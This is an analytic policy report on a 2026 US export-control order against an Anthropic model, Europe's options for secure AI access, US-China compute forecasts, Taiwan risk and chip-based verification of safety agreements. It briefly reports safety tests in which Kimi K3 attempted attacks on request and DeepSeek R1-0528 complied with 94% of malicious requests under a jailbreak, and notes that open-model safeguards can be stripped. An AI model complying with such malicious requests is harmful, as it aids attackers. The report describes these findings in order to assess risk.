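The United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked it.

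The letter relied partly on a rule meant to keep goods away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this rule against every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

European politicians reacted angrily. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight" (Euronews, 2026). But Europe may not have been the target. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials probably wanted to deal with a safety problem and used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available. Americans lost access too, which fits that explanation better than a plan to pressure Europe.

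The motive makes little practical difference to a European company. It had no notice, no exemption for being from an allied country and usually no right to compensation. When the government first made exceptions, on 26 June, the organisations it approved were American.

The economic damage was probably small. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) notes that most companies could do the same work with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. Security teams had more to lose, because they need to find flaws before attackers with equally good models do. A similar order covering several developers would do more harm. Such an order is plausible, since *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government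 also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Does ASML give the EU bargaining power?

AI Frontiers argues that Washington can't restrict American models for long while American companies depend on components from allies. ASML is the best European example of this dependence. If it stopped selling and servicing EUV machines, TSMC couldn't expand normally and would eventually struggle to maintain its output.

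But the EU couldn't simply order this. It has common rules on exports of sensitive goods, but national governments issue the licences, so the decision would normally fall to the Netherlands. The Dutch government would have to give up sales by the country's most valuable company to protect users across 27 countries. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows joint export restrictions, but only if another country is using trade or investment measures to force a policy change. Washington demanded nothing from Europe in June 2026, so the order would have been hard to bring under that law.

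ASML also depends on the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light sources for EUV machines in San Diego, and ASML could not replace them quickly. The US government could block those parts, or use its rules on foreign goods with American components to claim control over the finished machines. American parts made up less than 25% of an EUV machine's value in 2018, but the lack of even a small part can stop a machine from working.

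Even a complete halt in sales would take effect slowly, because the machines already in factories would keep running and TSMC could move production from phones to AI chips. The leading American AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, so there is a lot of capacity to move. Memory might run short sooner, since HBM is scarcer and both Samsung and SK Hynix use EUV for their newer DRAM. A halt in maintenance would take effect faster still. But it would most directly damage Taiwan and South Korea, whose help Europe would want, and it would raise the price of the chips that European data centres buy.

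The United States could retaliate within days by cutting off models, cloud accounts or chip-design software. In 2025, rare earths helped China get American limits on that software lifted, because manufacturers use them up continuously and a shortage soon stops production. ASML's machines last for many years, so refusing to sell new ones puts much less immediate pressure on the buyer.

ASML is probably more useful in negotiations over China. The proposed MATCH Act would press the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling and servicing more DUV machines there. The Dutch government could ask for reliable access to American models in return for agreeing. A threat to refuse is more credible than a threat to boycott TSMC because ASML would keep its sales. However, the United States could try to impose the restrictions through its own rules. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands have also joined Pax Silica,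 an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). Membership gives them a place to raise the issue, but it also suggests that they prefer cooperation to a confrontation over chips.

### Negotiating guaranteed access

The Decoder reported after the June order that European experts disagree about whether Europe should build its own models or secure access to American ones through contracts and trade policy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend some of both, because no single measure covers every risk.

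A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June because the company had to obey the order, so a useful guarantee would have to come from the US government. It could exempt European security agencies and operators of power grids or hospitals, or at least promise them advance notice. The exemptions of 26 June suggest that exemptions are technically possible, at least for a limited group of approved organisations.

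Europe would have to offer something in return. AI Frontiers suggests hosting more data centres for American developers, who are short of compute. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at xAI's Colossus site. If Anthropic relied as heavily on European data centres and customers, a ban would cost it more. But the company already had strong reasons to oppose the June order and couldn't prevent it, so hosting would help only if the US government cared about Anthropic's losses.

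The EU also has some legal power. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for the most capable general models, and it said it would seek access to models if necessary. This power could help its experts examine a model that a company wants to sell in Europe, but it can't force the United States to let European businesses use one.

Guarantees can also fail when countries need them most. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States.

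### Running models on European hardware

A European customer can lose access to a model even if it runs on a server in Europe. The June order applied to foreigners wherever they were, so a French bank using Fable 5 in an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt would have lost it too. To be safe from a remote shutdown, the bank or a European cloud company would need a copy of the model's parameters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't normally release the parameters of their best models, so for now European companies that want this protection mostly have to run open-weight models.

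A single copy is surprisingly cheap to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, they fill

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 GB.

A server with eight Nvidia B300s has about 2,300 GB of memory, enough for the model's parameters and some users' conversations. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $320,000. A large hospital group or a ministry could afford that, though it would also have to pay for the rest of the server, electricity and skilled staff. Serving millions of people would take many such servers, and each would sometimes be idle, whereas an American cloud company could give the spare capacity to another customer.

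Local hardware protects users from a sudden shutdown and keeps sensitive data under their control. They still depend on American chips to expand or replace that hardware. But if chip sales were banned, they would have years to adjust, because their existing servers would keep working.

### Relying on open-weight models

No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June order pushed European and Asian customers towards Chinese models for this reason. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also says that American controls can't reach the supply of Chinese models, and that these models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does.

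OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much from AI as six leading Chinese companies combined, so CEPA overstates China's position when it says that China already has the larger share of the world AI market. China may have the larger share by some measures of use, such as downloads. European customers evidently still pay for American models when they can get them.

How much users would lose by switching to open models depends on their work. A company that uses AI to summarise documents may hardly notice that its model is a few months behind, but a security agency may notice the difference because open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. Some open models also have weaker safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when British and American testers asked it to, and anyone who has an open model's parameters can try to remove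 its safeguards.

Chinese models also carry political risks. Beijing could stop companies from publishing future models, perhaps after someone used an earlier one to attack Chinese interests. Users would keep the old version, but it would fall further behind every month. A model may also have learned to follow Chinese censorship, or contain flaws that are hard to detect by testing. Running it on a properly isolated European server prevents it from sending data to its developer, but doesn't make its answers more reliable.

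Using Mistral's Large 4 reduces political risk by avoiding dependence on Beijing, but the model is weaker overall than the best Chinese models. A European organisation could install both Large 4 and a Chinese model and use whichever suits the task, though it would then have to test and maintain two systems.

### Training a model with other countries

Training AI models jointly with other countries could eventually protect Europe from decisions in Washington and Beijing. AI Frontiers lists Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as possible partners. It cites as examples of cooperation the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that four European countries developed together, and the merger of Canada's Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Japan and South Korea would bring chipmaking as well as money, and Britain has one of the strongest groups of AI researchers and testers outside the United States.

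Matching a leading AI company's spending on compute would be expensive for the EU but not impossible. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is about €44 billion, or 0.25% of the EU's annual GDP. That is also more than a fifth of the EU's annual budget, so national governments or private investors would have to provide most of the money. Money alone doesn't produce a leading model. Meta plans to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's whole defence budget, but its models still trail OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to AI Frontiers.

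In a cheaper project, the partners could try to match the best Chinese open models. One large gigafactory would have enough compute for the main training run, but they would still need good data, months of experiments and researchers as good as Moonshot's. They would control the resulting model, but it would probably be months behind the frontier, and they could download a Chinese model of similar ability for free. For the extra money, they would gain political independence, better support for their own languages and the experience needed to train the next model.

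Europe agreed to build Galileo, its satellite navigation system, in the early 2000s, and the first public services began in December 2016. The system was late but still worth having, because satellites remain useful for many years. An AI model can lose most of its advantage within a year, so governments that took ten years to agree on sites, contracts and each country's share of the work would produce an obsolete one. Joint training therefore needs a small team with the authority to decide quickly and a budget that continues after the first model. Governments may find these harder to agree on than the initial cost.

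## How the constraints affect who may lead in advanced AI

The United States will very likely have several times as much compute as China until at least 2030. Forecasts for later years diverge because China may by then make plenty of its own memory, stack its logic dies and perhaps print chips with EUV. Who leads therefore depends on when AI becomes powerful enough for a lead to be decisive. Many forecasters think that will happen when AI systems can do AI research themselves. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, models cannot yet build their successors without human help, which it calls "full" recursive self-improvement, but they may be able to soon.

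### Who expects what

The fullest case for a lasting American lead is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that an advantage in compute compounds because it allows more experiments and more automated research. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, the renting of foreign data centres and distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from those policies. But organisations that don't sell models reason similarly. CNAS (2025) describes the same self-reinforcing cycle, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that compute decides the race, and David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls compute the likely decisive factor.

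Some people who expect China to be well behind in the 2020s think it could win later. In an online discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a commenter writing as a co-author of AI Futures Project's compute forecast gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, because China might have mastered EUV by then and American data centres would be running short of electricity. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China will catch up much sooner, with HBM4 memory by 2028. That is hard to believe when most of CXMT's HBM3E, an earlier generation, still fails.

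Others doubt that compute is a good guide to who will lead. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes an argument that spread after DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in January 2025: if efficient models can match the leading ones on modest hardware, a country doesn't need enormous numbers of the best chips. Jensen Huang also plays down the idea of a decisive moment and treats self-improving AI as another step in normal development.

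Predictions from 2025 have a poor record so far. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year. Two months later, CNAS wrote that the gap should widen if trends continued. Chinese models have instead stayed some months behind. RAND's main argument, that compute also determines how much AI a country can use, holds up better than its forecast. A country with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model.

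### What the forecasts assume

Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute in 2031, measured by power, up from about 11% now. The United States would have just under 70%. China's figure comes from unpublished work by AI Futures Project, and the American figure is what remains after subtracting everyone else's share.

Measuring by power makes China look stronger than it is. If Chinese-owned chips still deliver about 40% as much compute per watt as chips elsewhere, China's share of rated compute in 2031 will be

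(0.15 × 0.4) ÷ (0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85) ≈ 6.6%.

The United States would then have about 4.6 times China's power capacity but 11.5 times its compute. The 40% may be too generous to China, because Nvidia says its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. This forecast assumes that SMIC can't get past 5 nm-class processes this decade and that Nvidia keeps to its schedule. Huawei could do better than this if its software improved very quickly or it gained access to a more advanced process.

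Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports a forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced-node chips by 2035. The forecast relies on a long expansion of China's chip factories, memory production and toolmaking. Self-sufficiency is also much easier to reach than parity, because China could meet two thirds of its own demand with 5 nm-class chips while TSMC was several generations ahead. The percentage would also rise if China imported less. Still, China may not need to match ASML to compete, as the title of Yu (2026), *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, suggests. Stacked dies and larger packages could make up for some of the difference, though each chip would cost more.

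Rhodium Group's forecast is the most useful for comparing policies because it includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It gives the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. The last column below converts the 2030 ratio into a delay, using the same rough formula that converted a tenfold gap into 11 months.

| American policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Implied delay in 2030 |
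|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting allowed through American cloud companies | Grows quickly | 7× | 3× | 5 months |
| Renting allowed through American cloud companies | Grows slowly | 7× | 5× | 8 months |
| Strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | Grows quickly | 12× | 5× | 8 months |
| Strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | Grows slowly | 12× | 17× | 14 months |

Strict export controls would have a large effect in 2027 however many chips China makes, but by 2030 they would matter much more if Chinese production falls short of expectations. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is an inconsistent middle course between strict and loose controls, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing.

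The estimate of a fivefold gap under strict controls looks optimistic for China. If Nvidia makes 100 million H100-equivalents (H100e) a year from 2028 to 2030 and 72% of them go to the United States, American data centres will gain about 216 million. For the gap to be only fivefold, Chinese companies would need more than 40 million. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030, after less than 1 million in 2028, so it would make perhaps 20 million over the three years. Other Chinese designers would have to supply much of the rest.

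None of these scenarios produces Anthropic's upper figure of 24 months. By the same formula, a 24-month delay would require a 144-fold gap in compute (12 × 12), unless Chinese developers also learned new methods more slowly. Anthropic wants to slow that learning by stopping distillation. So far, the actual delay has been shorter than the formula implies.

The same gap in compute could also mean a longer delay if compute grows more slowly. The formula assumes that developers' compute grows fourfold a year and that better methods triple its effect each year. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's compute will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. If growth in developers' compute slowed to that rate and methods kept improving as fast as before, effective compute would grow 3.75-fold a year, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would be 15 months behind instead of eight.

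### If decisive AI arrives before 2030

The United States would be the clear favourite in this case, because China's main limits would still hold. New memory lines take years to reach good yields, Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend before 2030, and nobody expects commercial Chinese EUV by then.

China's best chance of leading would be to put most of its chips into one project. AI Futures Project estimated that the leading American project would have 15–20% of the world's compute, and a merged Chinese project would have 10%. The American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, a much smaller gap than the one between the two countries. The gap would have been even smaller at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had about as much compute as all of China.

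A merger would be expensive, because Chinese companies would have to stop serving many of their customers. The combined compute would also consist of different kinds of chips in distant data centres, which would make it poorly suited to pre-training. It would be more useful for running thousands of AI systems as researchers, since each can work largely on its own. The US government could respond by combining American companies' compute.

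The importance of a few months' lead depends on how fast self-improving AI makes progress. If automated research were ten times as fast as today's, a rival three months behind would trail by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the present rate. If the time needed for experiments and data centre construction kept progress close to its current speed, the rival would reach the same point three months later, probably before the leader could do much with its advantage. According to Rhodium Group, disagreement about how fast self-improving AI would progress is fundamental to the American debate on chip controls.

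### If it arrives in the 2030s

Another commenter in the CloudMatrix discussion argues that the chip shortage keeps China out of contention mainly if advanced AI comes soon. If it comes later, either China's 7 nm chips will become too inefficient to compete with American sites of 5 GW or more, or China will learn to make its own 5 nm and then 3 nm chips without falling too far behind.

Huawei's plans suggest that it could make progress even without EUV. It plans to increase the density of its phone chips from 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 to 400 million in 2031, counting every stacked layer. Epoch AI thinks the increase could come from a third layer, more complete folding or tighter layouts. But large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips, and Nvidia also expects to be stacking by 2028.

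China's other advantage is electricity. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chips a quarter as efficient as the best can still be worthwhile for inference where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. This works only if the chips themselves are cheap, and electricity is currently a small part of a data centre's cost. Cheap power therefore can't make up for scarce chips in 2026. It could matter a great deal if Chinese factories made tens of millions of mediocre chips at low prices.

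The faster the world adds compute, the more easily a latecomer can gain ground. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old, so a country with good new factories could raise its share quickly. When it grows 1.25-fold a year, only 20% is that new. A slowdown before Chinese factories are ready would therefore help the United States keep its share, at least until the older chips wore out.

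American export controls may help the United States in the 2020s but weaken its position somewhat in the 2030s. American Affairs argues that the controls forced Chinese chip factories to try inferior domestic tools that they would otherwise have kept avoiding. The toolmakers gained customers and experience as a result. The controls are therefore good for Washington if decisive AI comes soon, but less so if it takes until 2035. However, China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, so its toolmakers would probably have improved without them, though more slowly.

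An early American lead in AI could last even after China catches up in chipmaking. If American companies automate AI research in 2029, Chinese factories that mature in 2035 may come too late to matter. Catching up in chips would therefore help China only if it has enough time and AI progress is gradual enough for the new chips to make a difference.

### Could the United States run out of electricity?

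Chips are a tighter limit than power for now. CNAS (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that the bottleneck is his company's wafer supply, not power.

The 2031 forecasts make this look less secure. Europe 2031 forecasts a world total of 373 GW, and the US share of just under 70% would be about 257 GW. That is more than half of the roughly 480 GW that the whole United States uses on average today, and building that much generation and transmission in five years would be extremely hard. China's 15% would be about 56 GW, only around 5% of its average electricity use.

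If American sites got only half the power in the forecast, the United States would still have 2.3 times as much capacity as China, and almost six times as much rated compute if the present difference in efficiency held. Companies could also build abroad. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 GW of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. A power shortage would therefore reduce the American lead and move part of it to other countries, but would be very unlikely to reverse it unless China also had many more chips.

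### What a Taiwan crisis would do

A war over Taiwan would hurt China's economy more than America's but could do more damage to the American AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. The estimate is based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It covers both a Taiwan shock and a wider separation of the two economies, and measures how dependent each economy is on chips of all kinds. China puts huge numbers of chips into phones, cars and appliances, so a shortage would stop much more than AI.

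Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, in its first year. It expects output to fall less in the United States (6.6%) than in China (11%) or the EU (10.9%).

For AI chips, the United States depends on Taiwan more than China does. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Nvidia's newest system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, while Chinese regulators have considered banning Chinese companies from using foreign foundries for advanced chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war would destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing and disrupt Chinese factories much less. Even if China captured the island, it would struggle to get TSMC's engineers to cooperate. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns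 that the United States will be the more vulnerable side if China becomes independent of Taiwan first.

If shipments from Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026, existing chips would keep running, so the American lead would last for some years. The world would have about 50 million H100e by then, with 36 million in the United States and 5 million in China. Using Chinese memory, Huawei would add around 1 million in each of the next two years. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China wouldn't reach 36 million until about 2031. This assumes that the war wouldn't interrupt SMIC's supplies of Japanese chemicals and machine parts, though it probably would. It also assumes that the United States would get no new supply from TSMC's Arizona plants, Samsung or Intel.

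An earlier war would thus leave the United States ahead for most of the decade. A war in the 2030s would be more dangerous for the United States, because Chinese production might be large and growing fast by then. Washington is trying to reduce the risk. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. Donald Trump expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the plants will make a meaningful difference in time, given shortages of workers and water. American factories also depend on China, which supplies more than 5% of their equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry,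 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*).

Experts disagree about whether export controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. Lawfare describes the "silicon shield", the idea that China won't attack Taiwan because it needs the island's chips, and suggests that cutting China off from those chips could weaken that deterrent. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks Beijing wants Taiwan whatever its economic value, in which case the shield never did much to deter an attack.

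### Stolen models and AI-designed chips

A thief who copied a leading model's parameters could immediately end the American lead in models. The parameters may fit on a few disks, as Kimi K3's 1,400 GB would. China has enough chips to run many copies of a model that size. A stolen research model would be especially valuable because it could help develop the next model.

Theft wouldn't give China more chips, however. With a tenth of the compute, it could run about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model as the American developer, which would start pulling ahead again with its next model. China could keep up only by stealing repeatedly. A single theft would do the most harm if it came just before a period of very fast progress, when a few months at the frontier could be decisive.

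AI could also help design chips and tune the machines that make them. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten semiconductor research and development. American companies would benefit first because they have the best models and can send their designs to TSMC, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño, its first in-house chip. But China might gain more from each improvement because so many of its dies and memory stacks fail. A model that found the causes of defects could raise output without new machines. However, a better design can't shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory, and an EUV light source needs extensive physical testing.

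### Europe as customer and supplier

JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race", and the forecasts support that. They show Europe's share of compute barely changing by 2031. By then, the Gulf states, India and other countries outside the three main regions are likely to have about 11% between them, twice Europe's share.

Europe can still influence whether the United States or China leads. Chinese factories will probably depend on ASML's machines into the 2030s, so a Dutch decision to stop servicing those machines would hold back Chinese production for years, and looser rules would speed it up. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States needs a coalition to match China's industrial scale, because China has a protected home market and vast production capacity. European customers would be a large part of that coalition's market.

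This influence is more useful if advanced AI comes late, because chipmaking machines delivered years ago will make most of the chips that matter before 2030. By 2035, Europe could have changed which chips China can make, built more data centres and perhaps trained better models of its own.

### Does a large lead make AI safer?

Developers need time to test a powerful model, work out why it misbehaves and train it again. A leader can use part of its lead for this work and still stay ahead. A six-month delay would use up most or all of the present American lead, but would leave a year if the lead were 18 months. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. Supporters of this view therefore want strict chip controls. Rhodium Group summarizes the view as holding that the United States can safely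 slow its own development only if China slows too.

Anthropic also worries about how a Chinese lead would affect safety. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Both findings describe older practices and models.

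If American companies slowed down, they might lose less of their lead than it seems. Chinese developers learn from American research and train their models on American models' outputs, so they would have less to copy during a slowdown. They would still catch up, but more slowly than usual.

The weak point in the argument is that companies, not countries, release models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were one point apart on Artificial Analysis's index, so the two companies are much closer to each other than either is to China's Moonshot. Even with a two-year lead over China, neither would have time to wait unless the other waited too. The American government would have to make both companies slow down or allow them to agree to do so.

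A government that leads in AI might not want to stop developing stronger models. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing and American AI runs much of the world economy. The lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but nobody stops developing stronger models. A government that had fought for years to get ahead could easily decide to use its advantage for military or economic gain instead.

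Denying chips to a rival can also intensify the race. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* describes how each side sees the other's defensive steps as attacks and responds. China restricts American chips and rehearses an attack on Taiwan, while the United States tightens its controls and becomes more dependent on the island. A Chinese government that feared permanent inferiority might cut safety work to catch up, or hide its most advanced projects.

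Anthropic believes that talks with China about safety would go best if the United States had a large lead. A government that is far behind has reason to want limits on the leader, but it may also suspect that any agreement is meant to keep it behind, and the leader has less need to offer anything in return. The two governments have started talking while the gap is small. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they agreed in May 2026 that safety measures are important and planned an official dialogue on AI for September. This is only modest evidence that a large lead isn't necessary, because discussing safety is much easier than accepting limits.

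### Checking an agreement by counting chips

An agreement to limit training would need a way to catch cheating, and the concentrated supply of chips could provide one. TSMC makes most of the processors, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the packaging plant, trace it to a data centre and later check that it was still there. They could use the number of chips at a site and how long the chips had run to calculate the largest model its owner could have trained. Big sites are also hard to hide because satellites can see their cooling equipment.

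Existing chips would be a serious problem for the inspectors. If the smuggled chips in China are equivalent to 660,000 H100s, as Epoch AI's median estimate suggests, they have more than 13 times the compute of the 50,000 H100s that could repeat Kimi K3's pre-training in 12 days. The true number could be less than half or more than twice that estimate. Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a developer would need only 1/27 as many chips after three years, and smaller clusters are easier to hide.

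Foreign suppliers' records would become less useful as China made more of its own chips. If China made 66% of its advanced chips by 2035, those records could cover only about a third of its supply. Inspectors could count the rest at SMIC, CXMT and a few other factories, but only if Beijing let them in. An agreement based on chip records would be easier to check if the United States and China reached it before Chinese production grew. But that is also when the United States has the largest lead and the least pressure to sign.
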